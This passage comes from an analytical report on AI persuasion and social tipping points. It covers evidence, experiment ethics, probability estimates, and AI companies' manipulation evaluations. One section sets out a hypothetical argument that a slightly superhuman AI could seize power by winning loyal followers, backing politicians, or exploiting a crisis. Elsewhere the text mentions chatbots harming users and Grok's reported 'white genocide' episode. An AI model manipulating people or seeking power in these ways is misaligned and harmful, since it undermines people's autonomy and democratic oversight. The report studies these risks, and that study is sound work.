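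Auditors who compare a biased chatbot's replies over time would likewise need an archive from before the crisis, because the company can change the chatbot's instructions back.

Even with good records, investigators would have to determine whether the change would have happened without the AI campaign. In a population that is about to tip, almost any event could start the cascade, so the campaign might have affected only the timing. To show that it did more, investigators would need evidence that the population had been far from tipping before the campaign, or that other large shocks had recently failed to move it.

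### Results that should change the estimate

Several tests could move a reasonable person in either direction.

| Test | Result that should raise belief in AI-driven cascades | Result that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation experiment with persuasive AI | Communities split into high and low groups above some treated share | Participation rises in proportion up to the highest share |
| Untreated neighbours | Change almost as much as treated people | Show no change even in heavily treated communities |
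| Follow-up after the campaign stops | New behaviour lasts where participation jumped | Participation returns to its starting level everywhere |
| Telling people that more others will act | Each extra point brings in more than one point of new participants | People don't respond, or stay at home |
| Survey of thresholds | Many thresholds bunched just above current participation | Most people would act, or refuse, whatever others did |
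| Records of a large AI operation | Exposed places change first and their neighbours follow | Millions see it and perceived norms don't move |

A single clear jump that other researchers could repeat would show that AI can tip at least one kind of population. Showing that tipping is rare would take many flat results, because each would show only that the population tested was not close to tipping. If 5% of populations could tip, researchers who tested 20 at random would still have about a 36% chance of finding none. They would need to test about 59 without seeing a cascade to conclude with 95% confidence that the share is below 5%.

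The choice of populations matters as much as their number. Fifty-nine experiments on basic income would be weak evidence about countries where people hide their opposition to the government. Researchers should write down beforehand how large a jump would count as a tipping point, at what treated share and after how long. Otherwise someone who expects cascades can say that the experiment stopped too early, and someone who doubts them can dismiss any jump as luck.

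### Experiments nobody should run

The most informative test would be to try to tip a real society with AI, but if it worked, hysteresis could prevent researchers from undoing it. Ending the trial when it starts to cause harm, as is usual, would therefore work only if they stopped before the tipping point, and they would be running the trial to find out where that point is.

Consent is difficult for a similar reason. A person can agree to talk with a persuasive chatbot, but the neighbours whose behaviour the researchers hope to change have not consented. The Reddit study of AI comments also tried to influence people without their consent, and a saturation experiment would do so by design. Telling everyone beforehand would be more honest but could weaken the persuasion under study.

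Repeating the 2010 Facebook experiment with a partisan message could also change who governs. Bond and colleagues estimate that the original, neutral message produced about 340,000 extra votes, and they point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. In a country that arrests protesters, participants whom an experiment persuaded to protest could go to prison.

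Researchers can learn a good deal within these limits. They can study harmless behaviour, such as recycling or joining a local group, and use only true messages. They can ask both a community's members and its representatives for permission, and choose a behaviour they know how to reverse. They can test whether warnings or a published poll stop a false majority from spreading by creating one only in a small group of volunteers. They can also study the effects of accidents, such as an outage that cuts one region off from a chatbot, without running an experiment on anyone.

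The safest experiments are the least like the cases people fear. An experiment on recycling, for example, involves no risk of arrest and no rival campaign. A government or company that tested persuasion on its own public might not accept any of the limits that keep such experiments safe, and it would have little reason to publish what it found.

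## How should the two bodies of evidence be combined into one estimate?

Nobody knows how close any particular society is to a tipping point, so an estimate has to allow for two possibilities. If a society is far from one, the effects of an AI persuasion campaign add up person by person and the total shift is small. If it is close, the same campaign could start a cascade.

Suppose a year of AI persuasion has a 99% chance of moving a country by 1 percentage point and a 1% chance of moving it by 30. The average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 30, or 1.29 points, though the country would actually move by either 1 point or 30. The next table varies the probability of the 30-point shift and keeps the sizes of both shifts fixed.

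| Chance of the 30-point change | Average shift | Part of the average due to the large change | Chance of at least one large change in 50 such campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.03 points | 3% | 5% |
| 1% | 1.29 points | 23% | 39% |
| 5% | 2.45 points | 61% | 92% |
| 10% | 3.90 points | 77% | 99% |

The average is a poor guide to the risk of a large change. Estimates of 0.1% and 5% for that risk differ by a factor of 50, but the averages they produce differ by less than 1.5 points. Doubling the small shift to 2 points would raise the average from 1.29 to 2.28 without making a large change any more likely.

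Which number matters more depends on the outcome. A 1-point shift may decide a close election. A government facing an uprising could ignore a shift that small but might not survive a 30-point one. If harm grew with the square of the shift, a 30-point shift would be 900 times as harmful as a 1-point shift, and the 1% chance of a 30-point shift would account for about 90% of the expected harm.

The last column assumes that the 50 campaigns are independent, but real campaigns would not be. If people everywhere react only weakly to one another, all 50 would fail, and if one campaign succeeded, others would copy it.

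### Which evidence bears on which number

The chance that AI causes a large change in a society is the chance that the society is near a threshold, multiplied by how much AI adds to its chance of tipping if it is. Only the added chance counts, because a society near a threshold may tip without AI. Suppose 5% of authoritarian states are near a threshold in a given year, and each of those has a 20% chance of an uprising without AI. If an AI campaign raises that chance to 25%, AI causes an uprising in 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, of all authoritarian states that year. Including the uprisings that would have happened anyway would give 1.25%, which is five times too high.

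Field experiments on persuasion are the reason to put the small shift near half a point for one campaign, as in the additive estimate, and not at 10 points. Studies of influence between friends mostly inform the small shift too, because a society far from any threshold still has a social multiplier. A multiplier of 3, like the one in the 2012 Facebook experiment, would turn half a point into 1.5 points without the society crossing a threshold.

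Estimating the chance that a society is near a threshold requires other evidence, such as surveys that compare private views with perceived norms, experiments designed to detect spread, and counts of how often similar societies have changed suddenly. Another persuasion trial that finds no effect should lower the estimate of the small shift but not the estimated chance of being near a threshold.

Persuasion trials help estimate the chance of the large change only by measuring the strength of the push, since a stronger push can tip populations further from their tipping point. In the earlier example, a one-point push tips a population only if its average threshold is between about 24.7% and 25.7%. If a country's average were equally likely to be anywhere from 24.7% to 64.7%, that push would have a 1-in-40 chance of tipping it, and a push half as strong would have a 1-in-80 chance. But the 40-point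 range is invented, and no persuasion trial could correct it. The true chance is probably lower, because ordinary events would already have tipped many of the populations closest to their tipping point.

### How much does the quiet record tell us?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence that AI-generated content was manipulating people at scale. How much this should lower the estimated chance of a large change depends on how many serious attempts there have been.

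Suppose a sceptic thinks each serious national campaign has a 0.1% chance of producing a large change, and a worried observer thinks the chance is 1%. If 200 such campaigns had produced no large change, that record would have had an 82% chance of occurring under the sceptic's estimate and a 13% chance under the observer's, so it would favour the sceptic by about six to one. With only 20 campaigns, the chances would be 98% and 82%, and the record would hardly distinguish between the two estimates.

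The number of serious attempts is probably closer to 20 than 200, since most of the AI operations that OpenAI has reported found little or no audience. The lack of evidence of a cascade therefore barely lowers the chance of one.

### Where a large change is more likely

Strong incentives to follow others, like those in a bank run, raise the chance of a cascade most. A wide gap between what people privately think and what they say in public also raises it.

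Weak institutions make it harder to stop a false rumour, because a bank's denial or a state's deposit insurance won't reassure people who trust neither the bank nor the state. Informational cascades also last longer where nobody is free to publish opposing evidence, because one good piece of public evidence can end a cascade.

These conditions don't always favour the same persuader. A government that controls the press and the only chatbot has no competing persuaders, but it usually wants to prevent a cascade. Outsiders who want to start one would have the least access to its people.

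The chance is lower in contests between well-known candidates, where voters have party loyalties, vote in secret and hear from both sides. It is also lower where people stay home because they expect a large crowd, as the Hong Kong students did. The figures below are guesses about a single year, and a careful reader could defend numbers ten times higher or lower, though the order of the rows is easier to defend.

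| Setting | Chance of being near a threshold | Extra chance of tipping if near | Chance that AI causes a large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election between well-known candidates, with rival news sources | 0.5% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Authoritarian state with hidden opposition, where outsiders run the AI | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Bank with known losses and large uninsured deposits | 20% | 10% | 2% |

### The case for expecting little

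Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford's Reuters Institute, and Sacha Altay argue in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) that people have exaggerated the effect of generative AI on elections. They reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections. In a summary for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, they base much of their argument on the difficulty of mass persuasion.

Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, argues that political views are hard to move, that people are sceptical of political messages in general, and that every message competes for scarce attention. Simon also points out that participants in the largest study of AI persuasion were paid to hold the conversations, and expects people to discount chatbots they distrust, as they already do with politicians and newspapers.

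The argument about attention has held up best, given how little effect the covert chatbot had. The claim that views are hard to change fits opinions of presidential candidates better than opinions on policies, which chatbots have shifted much more. All these arguments concern the small shift, and they could be right even if a few societies were close to tipping.

Simon and Altay also warn that alarm can distract people from other harms, lead to bad policy and reduce trust in democracy. Raising the 1% in the two-state estimate just to be safe could therefore cause harm.

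Simon worries more about institutions that use AI carelessly. People in many countries already dislike the use of AI by governments, parties and the news media. If they come to believe that politicians are using AI to meddle with elections, Simon argues, they may lose trust even if this rarely happens. This could bring a society nearer to a threshold even if AI persuades nobody, because institutions can't calm a panic if nobody believes them. But distrust could also make cascades less likely by weakening people's response to one another online, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

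### The case that a slight advantage is enough

Some AI-safety writers think that averages miss the main danger. They argue that an AI only slightly more persuasive than a talented human could gain great power without persuading a whole population. It could win the loyalty of a few capable people and help them work together, persuade the head of an AI company, or support several ambitious politicians at once and then concentrate on those who made progress. These writers point out that some dictators took over whole states with ordinary human abilities, and that some people have already damaged their own lives under the influence of a chatbot.

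By one measure, AI already has a slight advantage, since it beat elite debaters as long as it could write faster and more than they could.

The persuasion experiments can't test the rest of the argument. If a chatbot could turn one user in a million into a devoted follower, a service with 500 million users would gain 500 followers. But the covert group in the eight-week experiment had 1,422 people, so the chance that it included even one such person would be about 0.14%. A study of average effects would correctly report no effect, but it would not detect these rare cases.

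One reply is that societies push back, because people who seek power face rivals and the public adapts to new forms of manipulation once it notices them. Many of the dictators who succeeded did so after a war or an economic collapse, and most people with similar ambitions failed. Another reply is that evolution has shaped human minds for persuasion far more than for mathematics, so AI may find it harder to greatly surpass humans at persuasion. The contest with experts is only partial evidence against this, because winning a short written argument is very different from building a following.

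One response is that an AI could wait for a crisis, or that AI might cause one, for example through mass unemployment. A crisis would make a society more likely to be near a threshold, and a patient, well-organised AI would make a society near one more likely to tip. The argument is much weaker for a stable society, where a few hundred followers would still face police, courts and rivals.

### What AI companies test

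OpenAI used to test its models for persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets which safeguards a model needs before release. It stopped in April 2025, by which time its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would track a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It now handles persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company was downgrading or excluding key risks.

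OpenAI did not say in the announcement which criterion persuasion failed. Ordinary persuasion would fail the last one, because it works slowly and fades. A cascade might meet it, since a cascade can be sudden and hysteresis can make it hard to reverse, but nobody can yet measure how likely one is. The criteria are therefore better suited to assessing the small shift than the large change.

Manipulation returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company had published by May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference and influence operations, as one of four systemic risks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the same four in a sample policy based mainly on a draft of the European Union's code of practice. Manipulation therefore seems to have returned more because of regulation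 than because of new evidence.

OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It also has no risk tiers for manipulation, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

By contrast, Google DeepMind announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April 2026, still calls the threshold exploratory. The update added lower warning levels for some other dangers but not for manipulation. It also argues against costly security measures to protect such models from theft, because the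 harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself. That argument is reasonable for persuasion that adds up over months, but less so for a bank run that lasts two days.

The company tested Gemini 3 Pro against this threshold before releasing it in November 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 people in Britain either talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them or read flashcards arguing for or against a position. The chatbot did better than the flashcards on most measures but no better than the previous model, and the results were not close to the level that would have triggered a warning.

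A later, larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. On policy, the chatbot changed more minds than one-sided flashcards and made more people willing to sign a petition, but it did not clearly increase donations. It was most effective on investments and least on health. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a model that passes a test in Britain could behave differently elsewhere.

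The researchers told some versions of the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In conversations about policy, 30.3% of these versions' replies used such tactics, compared with 8.8% for versions that were only given a hidden goal. But the more manipulative versions were often no more persuasive, and people changed their beliefs less in conversations that appealed to fear or guilt. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor way to estimate their effect on people.

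All of Google DeepMind's tests measure conversations with a chatbot. They bring each person to the chatbot, so they can't measure reach, and they treat each person separately, so they can't measure spread. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their method only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or societies and does not cover the use of AI to write material for influence campaigns. OpenAI's monitoring fills part of this gap by rating how widely an operation's posts travel, but it doesn't measure whether people who see the posts go on to influence others.

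Testing a model alone could not show whether it would push a country past a tipping point, because the same model might barely affect one country and tip another. A company would also have to know how close the country was to its tipping point, and none of these policies requires it to find out.

The policies are also aimed mainly at outsiders who misuse a model. Google DeepMind's framework relies on background checks and access restrictions to deal with misuse by insiders. Those controls could stop a rogue employee, but not a company whose leaders had decided to steer its users. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, but the "white genocide" episode in 2025 came from Grok's own behaviour in ordinary conversations. Testing a model's capabilities would not show what instructions its owner will give it.
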